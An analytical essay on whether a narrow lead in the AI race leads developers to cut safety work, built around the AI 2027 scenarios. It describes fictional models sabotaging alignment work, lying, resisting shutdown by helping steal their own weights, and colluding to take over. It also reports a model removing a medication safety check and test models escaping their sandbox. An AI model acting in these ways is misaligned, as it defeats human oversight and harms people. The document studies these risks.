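# Close Races to Superintelligence: Whether a Narrow Lead Pushes Developers to Cut Safety

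## What a lead is, and why safety work takes time

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States are some months ahead of those in China, and many commentators argue that the smaller this lead is, the less time the leading developer will believe it can spend on safety. They fear that a developer with a lead of only a month or two would continue despite warning signs and could lose control of a system far more capable than any person.

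The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, but the argument is older. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety and that the worst risks would come in a tight race. People draw opposite conclusions from this. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's "AI czar", argued that every month counts and the United States needs to move fast because it is "only six to nine months ahead of China", a remark that appears in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs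 on American chips*.

### The terms

A lead is how much sooner one developer or country reaches a given level of AI capability than its nearest rival, usually stated in months. The one ahead is the leader, and the one behind is the follower. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) place artificial general intelligence (AGI) one stage before superintelligence. AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and they think superintelligence might follow soon after.

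An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes this from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, whereas a misaligned system does harm its developers did not intend. Misalignment can be hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a model's behaviour, whatever goals produce it, so quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour later. They add that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. If a misaligned system is also very capable, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. Cutting safety means shortening, weakening or skipping tests, safeguards or research that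 a developer would otherwise have completed before moving on.

### Months, capability and unreleased models

A lead can be measured in capability as well as in months, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In November 2026, the best public American model scored 65 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Converting that 18-point gap into months requires knowing how fast scores have been rising. The research group Epoch AI made this conversion for a different pair of models and got six to seven months.

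Some theorists leave time out altogether. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of two rivals, the lead is a number Δ, the frontrunner's relative advantage in capability. If both sides pause, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ stands for uncertainty about the technology. At Δ = 0 the chances are even. When Δ equals σ the frontrunner wins about 73% of the time, and when Δ is twice σ about 88%. So an advantage of a given size is worth a lot when the route to superintelligence is well understood and rather little when it is not.

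The size of the lead also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to the American lead implied by release dates. The lead that includes unreleased models is more relevant to the claim about safety, because a company can train a dangerous model and use it to build the next without ever releasing it. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, employees of both companies reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

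A leader does not know its true lead, so it acts on a guess about what its rivals have in their data centres. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capability is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A developer that is eight months ahead but believes it is only two months ahead would feel the same pressure as if its lead were two months.

### Where safety costs time, and where it does not

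The claim depends on a real trade-off between speed and safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains how one arises, using a simple model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The highest level of capability that a developer knows how to handle safely is what Carlsmith calls its safety range, and development is safe while the developer's actual capability level stays below it. Tests show roughly where the developer stands. If capability is about to overtake the safety range, the developer needs to hold capability back until safety research catches up, and a developer that cannot do this gains little from testing.

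Suppose racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of models then lasts half as long before the next replaces it, so researchers have half the time to study it and use it for safety research. They do less safety work at each level of capability, and so have done less in total by the time any given level arrives.

The same two authors set out a serious reply, which is that safety research may itself depend on more capable models, both as objects of study and as researchers. If so, a month of delay early on achieves little. People who worry a great deal about losing control of AI have accepted this reasoning. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises an imaginary developer to scale up its capabilities aggressively until AI has sped up AI software research more than threefold, and to devote most of its safety resources before then to preparation. *distillation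 of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible developer with a lead of one to twelve months. That plan puts the main pause later still, when AI systems can automate both AI research and safety research. On this view, the trade-off is mild now and becomes severe near the end, when a month of safety work would accomplish the most and a month of delay might also do the most harm.

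Different kinds of safety work vary considerably in the resources they use. Shah and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's technical approach, which aims to prevent misuse by first identifying dangerous capabilities and then applying security, access restrictions, monitoring and safeguards within the model.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is cheap relative to the rest of the business. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the tests called for by laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would cost a large company perhaps $25 million a year, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a single future model. People at AI companies told the writer that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. A further round of rules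 might add another 1%. The essay also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of computing power, a 2% rise in costs would shorten it by three to six days. These are one writer's estimates, based partly on unnamed insiders, and they cover only the cost of looking for danger. Responding to any danger the tests find is a separate and much larger expense.

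Alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, takes computing power and staff that could have gone into capabilities. But customers also want a model that does what they ask. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending in general is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should encourage spending to prevent many kinds of accident. On this account, the neglected part is forward-looking research into rare catastrophes, which doesn't improve anything customers will notice this year.

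Security is slow to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels, and that no quick fix of a few months would get them to the fourth or fifth, where they could hope to resist a determined state. Yet a follower that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can wipe out the lead in a day. Because security protects the lead, even a developer that cares only about winning has reason to work on it.

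Staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few testers before the public, reduces sales. But it need not slow progress in capability because, as ChinaTalk points out, the company can keep building in private. It may even hurt followers more than the leader, since followers gain from staying close behind and learning from the leader's models, methods and published results. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save effort by riding in another's slipstream.

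Speed and safety do conflict when developers have to investigate a warning sign. Suppose a test suggests that a model has been deceiving them. They could train it until the sign disappears, but because many goals can produce the same behaviour, they might only teach it to hide the problem better. To find out what is wrong, they may have to stop scaling, study the model and perhaps train it again from an earlier stage, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. Speed and safety also conflict whenever the safe way of building a system remains more expensive than the unsafe way, a difference researchers call the alignment tax. The roadmap warns that if the tax stays high, a leader could solve the problem and share the solution, and its competitors could still decline to use it.

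The roadmap treats the lead as time that the leader can use for a pause. Suppose both developers work at the same speed, with the leader L months ahead, and the leader then slows to a fraction s of that speed while the follower keeps its pace. The follower catches up after L/(1 − s) months. In that time the leader makes progress that would have taken sL/(1 − s) months at full speed, so slowing down has given it exactly L extra months. With a two-month lead, it can stop for two months or go at half speed for four, and either way it gets two extra months for safety. In practice the leader would want to keep some of its lead, because the roadmap predicts that even trustworthy AI systems, once in charge of further development, would need time to proceed safely. The roadmap describes misaligned AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan.

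The follower's speed may well depend on the leader's. If the leader's security is bad and the follower advances mostly on leaked models and algorithms, the follower slows when the leader does. In that case, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* calls an early slowdown "basically free".

### Why coming first might matter so much

Companies in most industries survive coming second. The argument about AI is more alarming because of what might happen near the end of the race, and it depends on two further ideas.

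One is that AI speeds up AI research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Each better system helps to build the next one faster. Researchers call the runaway form of this an intelligence explosion. The hypothesis is contested. Rendall and colleagues cite philosophers on both sides, and sceptics point out that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues also describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half of the participants saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

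When AI speeds up research, the same lead in months becomes a larger gap in capability. Forecasters measure this speedup with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 10, a two-month lead equals twenty months of research at the human pace, so the gap in capability is ten times as large.

The other idea is a decisive advantage, a technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would be enough to secure one. If capability is divided into numbered levels, supporters of racing seem to assume that at some point a lead of one level is enough to dominate. It might instead take a much larger lead, such as level 30 against level 15, and a follower who can steal or imitate the leader's models may never fall that far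 behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a similar objection, asking how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter.

How much a month matters to the leader depends heavily on who is right. If only a wide gap is decisive and research continues at something like its present pace, a leader a few months ahead has no decisive advantage to lose, and gives up fairly little by delaying a month. If an intelligence explosion stretches those months into a wide gap, giving them up could hand the decisive advantage to the follower. However, the leader's behaviour depends on what it believes, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that key decision-makers do appear to believe that winning would decide the fate of humanity.

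### Two races

AI companies are racing one another while the United States races China, and a developer's lead can be quite different in the two races. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one in China. The nearest rival of an American leader is quite likely to be another American company. If the leader slows down alone, it uses up its lead over that rival, which may be a matter of weeks even when China is more than half a year behind. The national lead becomes available for safety work only if the other American companies slow down too, by agreement or because a law requires it.

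In public argument, people often cite the race between nations instead of the race between companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that OpenAI opposed certain rules, including rules on copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt America's chances against China. Anthropic says that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Paul Triolo, a critic, describes the underlying narrative in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* as the idea that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Astral Codex Ten questions the sincerity of some who invoke this narrative, since several of the loudest opponents of safety rules also favour selling advanced chips to China, which would reduce the United States' advantage far more than the rules would.

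It is uncertain whether China is running the same race. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and Astral Codex Ten says it plans to follow a year or two behind in models while winning on their use in factories, drones and robots. More recent evidence points somewhat the other way. In November 2026, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that heads of Chinese AI companies now talk openly about self-improving AI, and that one of the companies, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that these companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. An American developer could feel the pressure in either case, because even a follower that is only keeping pace will catch up if the leader stops for long enough.

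## The two-month argument in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. To avoid singling out real companies, it uses a fictional American leader, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese follower, DeepCent. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is working against it. DeepCent is two months behind, and OpenBrain has to decide whether to stop using the model.

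### How the lead shrinks to two months

In the middle of 2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between real American and Chinese models. DeepCent catches up after Chinese spies copy the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027 and it starts using the model, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research into algorithms, for its own research. In a summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, blames the theft for some of the competitive pressure that follows. OpenBrain's American rivals have no stolen model, and in July they are only approaching what OpenBrain could do in January.

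In August of the scenario, according to the web edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a progress multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has one of 10. DeepCent is two months behind, which is consistent with OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 in June. DeepCent also has about 10% of the world's computing power, half of OpenBrain's 20%. The Chinese government fears losing and makes overtures about arms control, but American officials would rather extend their lead, and no agreement follows.

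In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4 and runs 300,000 copies of it, which raise the multiplier to about 50. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but rewarded honesty only where OpenBrain could check it. It values success and further AI progress, and treats most of its other instructions as obstacles.

OpenBrain does not know this, but it has some evidence. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though they had been putting effort into subtle sabotage. Probes, which are tools for detecting particular kinds of thought inside a model, suggest that copies are thinking about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to. Neither result is conclusive, because the probes also raise false alarms and AI models often behave oddly for harmless reasons.

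The safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, go back to the weaker Agent-3 and use it to design a new model that people can understand and trust. The company's leaders are interested but answer that the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, where the two sides repeat their arguments. Those who want to continue add that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and that both options seem extreme. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

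The AI Futures Project points out that the people deciding whether to slow down would also lose a lot of power by doing so. Even within the story, the narrow lead is therefore not their only reason to continue.

### Two endings

The story then splits. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

If OpenBrain continues, it applies some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4 instead of obeying OpenBrain. By November, DeepCent has fallen three months behind. The Chinese leader, frightened by his own experts' case that AI is misaligned, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. Agent-5 gradually gains the government's trust, and both countries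 build up robots and weapons. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace that serves only themselves. In 2030 their joint successor wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones.

By the time OpenBrain rejects the treaty, its lead has grown from two months to three. Its leaders said in October that they could not stop because DeepCent was close. In November they see no need to stop, since DeepCent is falling behind. In this ending, the extra month of lead does not change their choice.

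If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research, and the copies' contradictions reveal lies that persuade OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, a model that reasons in English so that people can follow its thinking. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, and the two companies' models are about equally capable.

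Kokotajlo and colleagues then give the United States two ways to recover. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. Meanwhile, American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25%, and later by 40%. By February 2028, OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150, and it later builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

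OpenBrain can slow down without losing its lead because the United States has a great deal of computing power outside the company and a President willing to seize it. The merger also ends the race among American companies, one of which might otherwise have overtaken OpenBrain.

By January 2028, DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. It chooses a safety method that is quick and reduces performance only slightly, and the method fails. When OpenBrain, the leader, reaches superintelligence in April, some of its staff beg for more time to check that the model is safe. They don't get it because DeepCent is close behind. The model happens to be aligned.

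### The argument in five premises

The case for continuing rests on five premises, some of which OpenBrain's leaders leave unspoken:

1. Whoever reaches superintelligence first decides the future.
2. The rival will not stop, whatever the leader does.
3. A victory for the rival would be about as bad as losing control of AI.
4. The safety work would take longer than the lead.
5. The warning is uncertain, so the model may be safe after all.

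A small calculation helps to show how they fit together. Give a value of 1 to winning with an AI that people control, and 0 to a disaster in which they lose control. Let r be the value of coming second, p the probability that continuing ends in disaster, and q the probability that a pause costs the leader the race. Assume for now that a pause removes the danger completely. Continuing is then worth 1 − p on average, and pausing is worth 1 − q(1 − r), so continuing is better only if

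p < q(1 − r).

If a pause is certain to lose the race and coming second is as bad as disaster (q = 1, r = 0), the leader should continue even at a 99% risk of disaster. If coming second is instead half as good as winning, the leader should accept no more than a 50% risk. If a pause also has only a one-in-five chance of losing the race, the limit falls to 10%.

If coming first does not decide the future, even a modest risk of disaster would justify a pause. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives only one side the powers of advanced AI. He argues that if both sides had them, a plan to kill everyone with biological weapons would be far from certain to work. He is writing about people defending themselves against a hostile AI, but similar reasoning applies to a country whose AI is a few months behind its rival's.

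If OpenBrain's rival would stop when it did, OpenBrain would not have to choose between safety and its lead. Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he did not know whether the United States could pause, because China might keep going. Yet in the scenario China is interested in arms control in August, and in the race ending it asks for a pause in November. The harder problem is trust. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause in December, but neither government believes that technical checks could guarantee the other's honesty.

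American leaders might also dread a future run by the Chinese government and still think it much better than extinction. They would then have reason to accept some risk from Agent-4, but not unlimited risk. However, people can believe that a Chinese victory would be disastrous for reasons unrelated to the Chinese government. DeepCent's model is misaligned in both endings, so if OpenBrain stopped and DeepCent did not, the disaster could come from China instead. China therefore has a reason to stop too, since it would gain nothing by winning with an AI it could not control.

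If the safety work took less time than the lead, OpenBrain could finish it and still come first, so the claim that a pause hands the future to China would fail. If OpenBrain were certain that Agent-4 was misaligned, it would know that racing ahead could not bring it victory. Better evidence about Agent-4 could therefore have changed the decision even with DeepCent two months behind, so research on detecting misalignment is useful to a developer whose main aim is to win.

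### What two months are worth

The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* accounts for the time that experiments take, so it is lower than the speedup in writing code. At a multiplier of 25, two calendar months bring 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or a little over four years.

The 25-fold speedup applies only to algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of about (25 + 1)/2 = 13, so two months bring about 26 months of ordinary progress.

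The 50 months are the progress OpenBrain would give up by stopping for the next two months, if its multiplier would otherwise have stayed at 25. The existing gap is smaller, because it opened between June and August while the multiplier was still rising from 10 to 25. If it rose steadily, it averaged 17.5, and DeepCent is 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress behind. At a constant multiplier of 10, DeepCent would cover that distance in three and a half months, but it would probably take less time because its multiplier would rise as its models improved.

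By the time the committee votes in October, the multiplier is at least 50, so two months of research nominally equal at least 100 months at the normal pace. But the multiplier measures speed, and AI Futures Project warns that research eventually meets diminishing returns. In its example, AI speeds up research a hundredfold, and researchers reach the limits of a technology in 18 to 36 days instead of five to ten years. A hundred months is more than eight years, so OpenBrain might reach similar limits within its two months. If so, a pause at that point would sacrifice much less progress than the multiplier suggests, because OpenBrain would have little left to discover until someone found a new approach.

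### The lead as a time budget

If the leader stops for safety work while the follower keeps its pace, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. The table compares the two-month lead in *AI 2027* with a nine-month lead, the top of the range Sacks gave for the real American lead.

| Length of safety work | Starting with a two-month lead | Starting with a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One month | One month ahead | Eight months ahead |
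| Two months | Level | Seven months ahead |
| Six months | Four months behind | Three months ahead |

Even a two-month lead leaves room for some safety work. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers take roughly a month to establish that Agent-4 has been lying. Replacing it takes longer, because Safer-2, the first aligned model about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, arrives in January 2028, about three months after the committee's vote. So OpenBrain has time to find out whether the warning is real, but not to fix the problem before its lead runs out. It makes sense to decide separately whether to investigate the warning and whether to replace the model, and the committee roughly does so. It votes to slow down and reassess, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after finding evidence that it lied.

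A developer seldom knows in advance how long safety work will take. With a nine-month lead, it could start without knowing whether the work would take one month or six. With a two-month lead, it would have to rely on the work being short, and it might prefer not to examine safety problems too closely.

If sabotage cuts the follower's speed by a fraction c, a lead of L months lasts for L/(1 − c) months. The 25% loss that DeepCent suffers would extend a two-month lead to about 2.7 months, and the later 40% loss would extend it to 3.3. That is roughly enough for three months of work, provided that the attacks begin at once and the leader's own defences do not slow it down, but OpenBrain meets neither condition in the scenario.

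The merged computing power is more important, because it allows OpenBrain to overtake DeepCent after losing its lead. A country with much more computing power than its rival can therefore spend longer on safety work than the length of its lead, as long as it can survive being level or slightly behind for a month or two.

### Two rivals one month behind

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a second scenario, in which the race is closer. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. DeepCent starts more than six months behind and again catches up by theft. A writer who gives his name as Steven wrote the scenario during a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were heavily involved.

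In some ways the closer race makes the companies less careful. None of them wants to slow down and lose to the others, and they rush their models to market to raise money for more computing power. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die.

But the deaths also cause public anger, and after finding that the incident was not isolated, NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, devotes 7% to safety and at first avoids a more efficient form of reasoning that people cannot read. OpenBrain, the leader and the most reckless company in this story, devotes 3%. When tests suggest that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, the White House orders OpenBrain to shut it down despite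 the risk of losing to China. Officials reason that if the United States races ahead with a misaligned AI, neither country will win.

Steven thinks a close race makes catastrophe more likely because it encourages companies to move computing power from alignment to capability. He gave this little weight in the story because OpenBrain already uses only 3% of its computing power for alignment in *AI 2027*, which leaves little to cut. He expects the earlier release of powerful models to reduce the danger by alerting the public and the government. He is unsure whether a greater variety of models helps or hurts.

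Comparing the two scenarios reveals little about the effect of a shorter lead, because Steven also made alignment slightly easier, made the government somewhat more competent, and had Agent-4 resist its shutdown. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and helps DeepCent's model, and in November the United States falls behind China.

In his comments on the new scenario, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the original slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and would realistically find some way to fight back. The calculation above assumed that a pause removes the danger. If the AI can already escape, a leader that pauses might lose its lead and still face the danger. This is a reason to slow down earlier, before a model can escape.

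### Criticism, replies and the pace of events

Some critics think the scenario is too optimistic even about what slowing down would achieve. Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". If he is right, slowing down for three months in late 2027 would probably not have saved anyone, and the committee's vote matters less than it seems.

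The slowdown also depends on a leak. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* defends the forecast that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, partly on the grounds that AI's most frightening capabilities will stay secret. In the scenario, the figure reaches 20% after the whistleblower goes to the press, and public pressure then helps swing the vote. Without the leak, most of the people weighing safety against the lead would have had a stake in keeping it.

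Others object to the scenario's single American leader. A discussion of Harms's essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Thoughts on AI 2027*, includes the complaint that the leading American companies are very close to one another and are likely to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and because spies steal secrets. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group's role-playing games do treat the companies separately. This author had come to see the race as closer than *AI 2027* implies, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to lead by a couple of months within a few years.

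Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, pays more attention to the follower. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he argues that a country on course to come second has a strong incentive to do something drastic. If the United States were going to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres, though he hopes the prospect would lead to a deal instead. A longer lead would give the leader more time for safety work but could also make the follower more desperate.

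A critic who writes as titotal also questions the value of this kind of forecasting, arguing that people should not base life decisions on models that lack strong conceptual justification or evidence. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. It compares the project's work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan.

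Comparing *AI 2027* to a war game seems fair. A war game can show that a path is coherent, with each person having an understandable reason for the next step, and it can draw attention to problems such as stolen weights, but it cannot show how often events would take that path. In *AI 2027*, the same committee hears the same evidence and votes 6–4 to race in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it judged that ending the most plausible, a view informed by about 25 role-playing games and comments from more than 100 people. It prefers the choice to slow down but recommends neither ending as a plan, and it left its policy proposals for later work. The group never reran the October vote with a nine-month lead, so the scenario offers no evidence about whether a longer lead would have changed the result.

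The authors have since moved their forecasts to later dates. Even at publication, they thought progress through 2027 might be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. In July 2025 they noted that revisions to their forecast had delayed their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. A superhuman coder is an AI that does all the coding work of a top company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. They still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

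In the second scenario, AI Futures Project argues that events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend mainly on how quickly AI advances once it is doing AI research. The two-month argument also depends mainly on that speed. If the leader's multiplier were 5 instead of 25 when the warning came, a two-month stop would make it lose ten months of ordinary progress in algorithms, or about six months of progress overall. That would still set the leader back, but it would be much harder to describe as handing over the future.

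## How a close race could lead to catastrophe, and who disagrees

A misaligned model wipes out humanity in one ending of *AI 2027*. A close race could also end in war or dictatorship, and secrecy between rivals could make each of these dangers harder to prevent. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing also makes the race dangerous. Governments want superintelligence first because they expect it to bring a decisive advantage, but a rival that expects the same has a motive to attack before they get it. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower would also be hard for its own developers to control, and whoever commanded it could use it against opponents at home.

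Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it doubts that the other will. A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Which of these a government faces depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Take the scale from OpenBrain's decision, where winning with an AI that people control is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0, and let m be the value of both sides holding back. If a government that races against a rival that has stopped always wins, racing is worth 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. The government then prefers mutual restraint only if m > 1 − p. This means m must be above 0.95 if the risk is 5%, but only above 0.6 if the risk is 40%. Governments that underestimate the danger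 will therefore act as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they are not.

### Loss of control

In this scenario, a developer believes a rival is close behind, so it shortens its tests or explains away a warning and starts using a misaligned model. The model improves until it can resist correction, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to leave it running, and by then nobody can stop it.

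Rendall and colleagues think a race makes the early steps more likely because it takes time and money away from safety research. They also warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each independently had a 10% chance of pressing on when they should stop, the chance that at least one would press on would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. So adding competitors raises the risk even if none of them becomes more reckless.

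Officials might also accept the danger knowingly. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. By the formula for OpenBrain's decision, officials would not have to think defeat nearly as bad as extinction to accept such a risk. If a pause were certain to lose the race, valuing second place at anything below 0.9 would justify a 10% risk.

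The weakest step in the argument is from a misaligned model to one that people cannot stop. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. But taking over would require much more than breaking rules to do well on a test. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

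Even if that step holds, a narrow lead matters only if the safety work developers skip because of it would have changed the result. A hurried developer may succeed anyway if alignment is easy, and if alignment would take ten years, a developer with a nine-month lead would fail just as one with a two-month lead would. The size of the lead matters most if alignment would take months to solve.

### Sabotage and preventive war

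This path begins when a country on course to come second attacks the leader, as Scott Alexander fears. The leader retaliates, and the fighting escalates, possibly to nuclear weapons. The blogger thezvi explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a country about to face a rival's superintelligence might strike first because it can't know what is coming, but knows that if it waits, it may be too late to act.

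Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to turn this threat into a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Since every major power knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from rushing to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already largely exists. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out what would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is rushing to superintelligence.

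If MAIM worked, it would weaken the two-month argument. The follower would stop the leader from securing the future by reaching superintelligence first, so the leader would lose little by spending another month on safety.

However, under MAIM a state would retaliate against research, which is harder to recognize as a threat than the attacks that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent. A rival has to judge from outside when ordinary research has turned into a bid for dominance. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 10 in June to about 50 in September, which would give DeepCent roughly three months to notice, work out what it meant and act. A government that reacted too early might bomb a harmless project. Cyberattacks also might not do enough damage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argue against MAIM in their reply,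 *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

The least plausible step toward a preventive war is a government's decision to risk nuclear war over a rival's software, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that many governments would take it. Superintelligence is still theoretical, policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Dismissing superintelligence makes war less likely, but it also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. An AI race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

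The leading side could also be the one that attacks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former Obama-era national security adviser. The report calls on the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development and to consider striking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. In such a strike, the United States would be using force to protect its lead.

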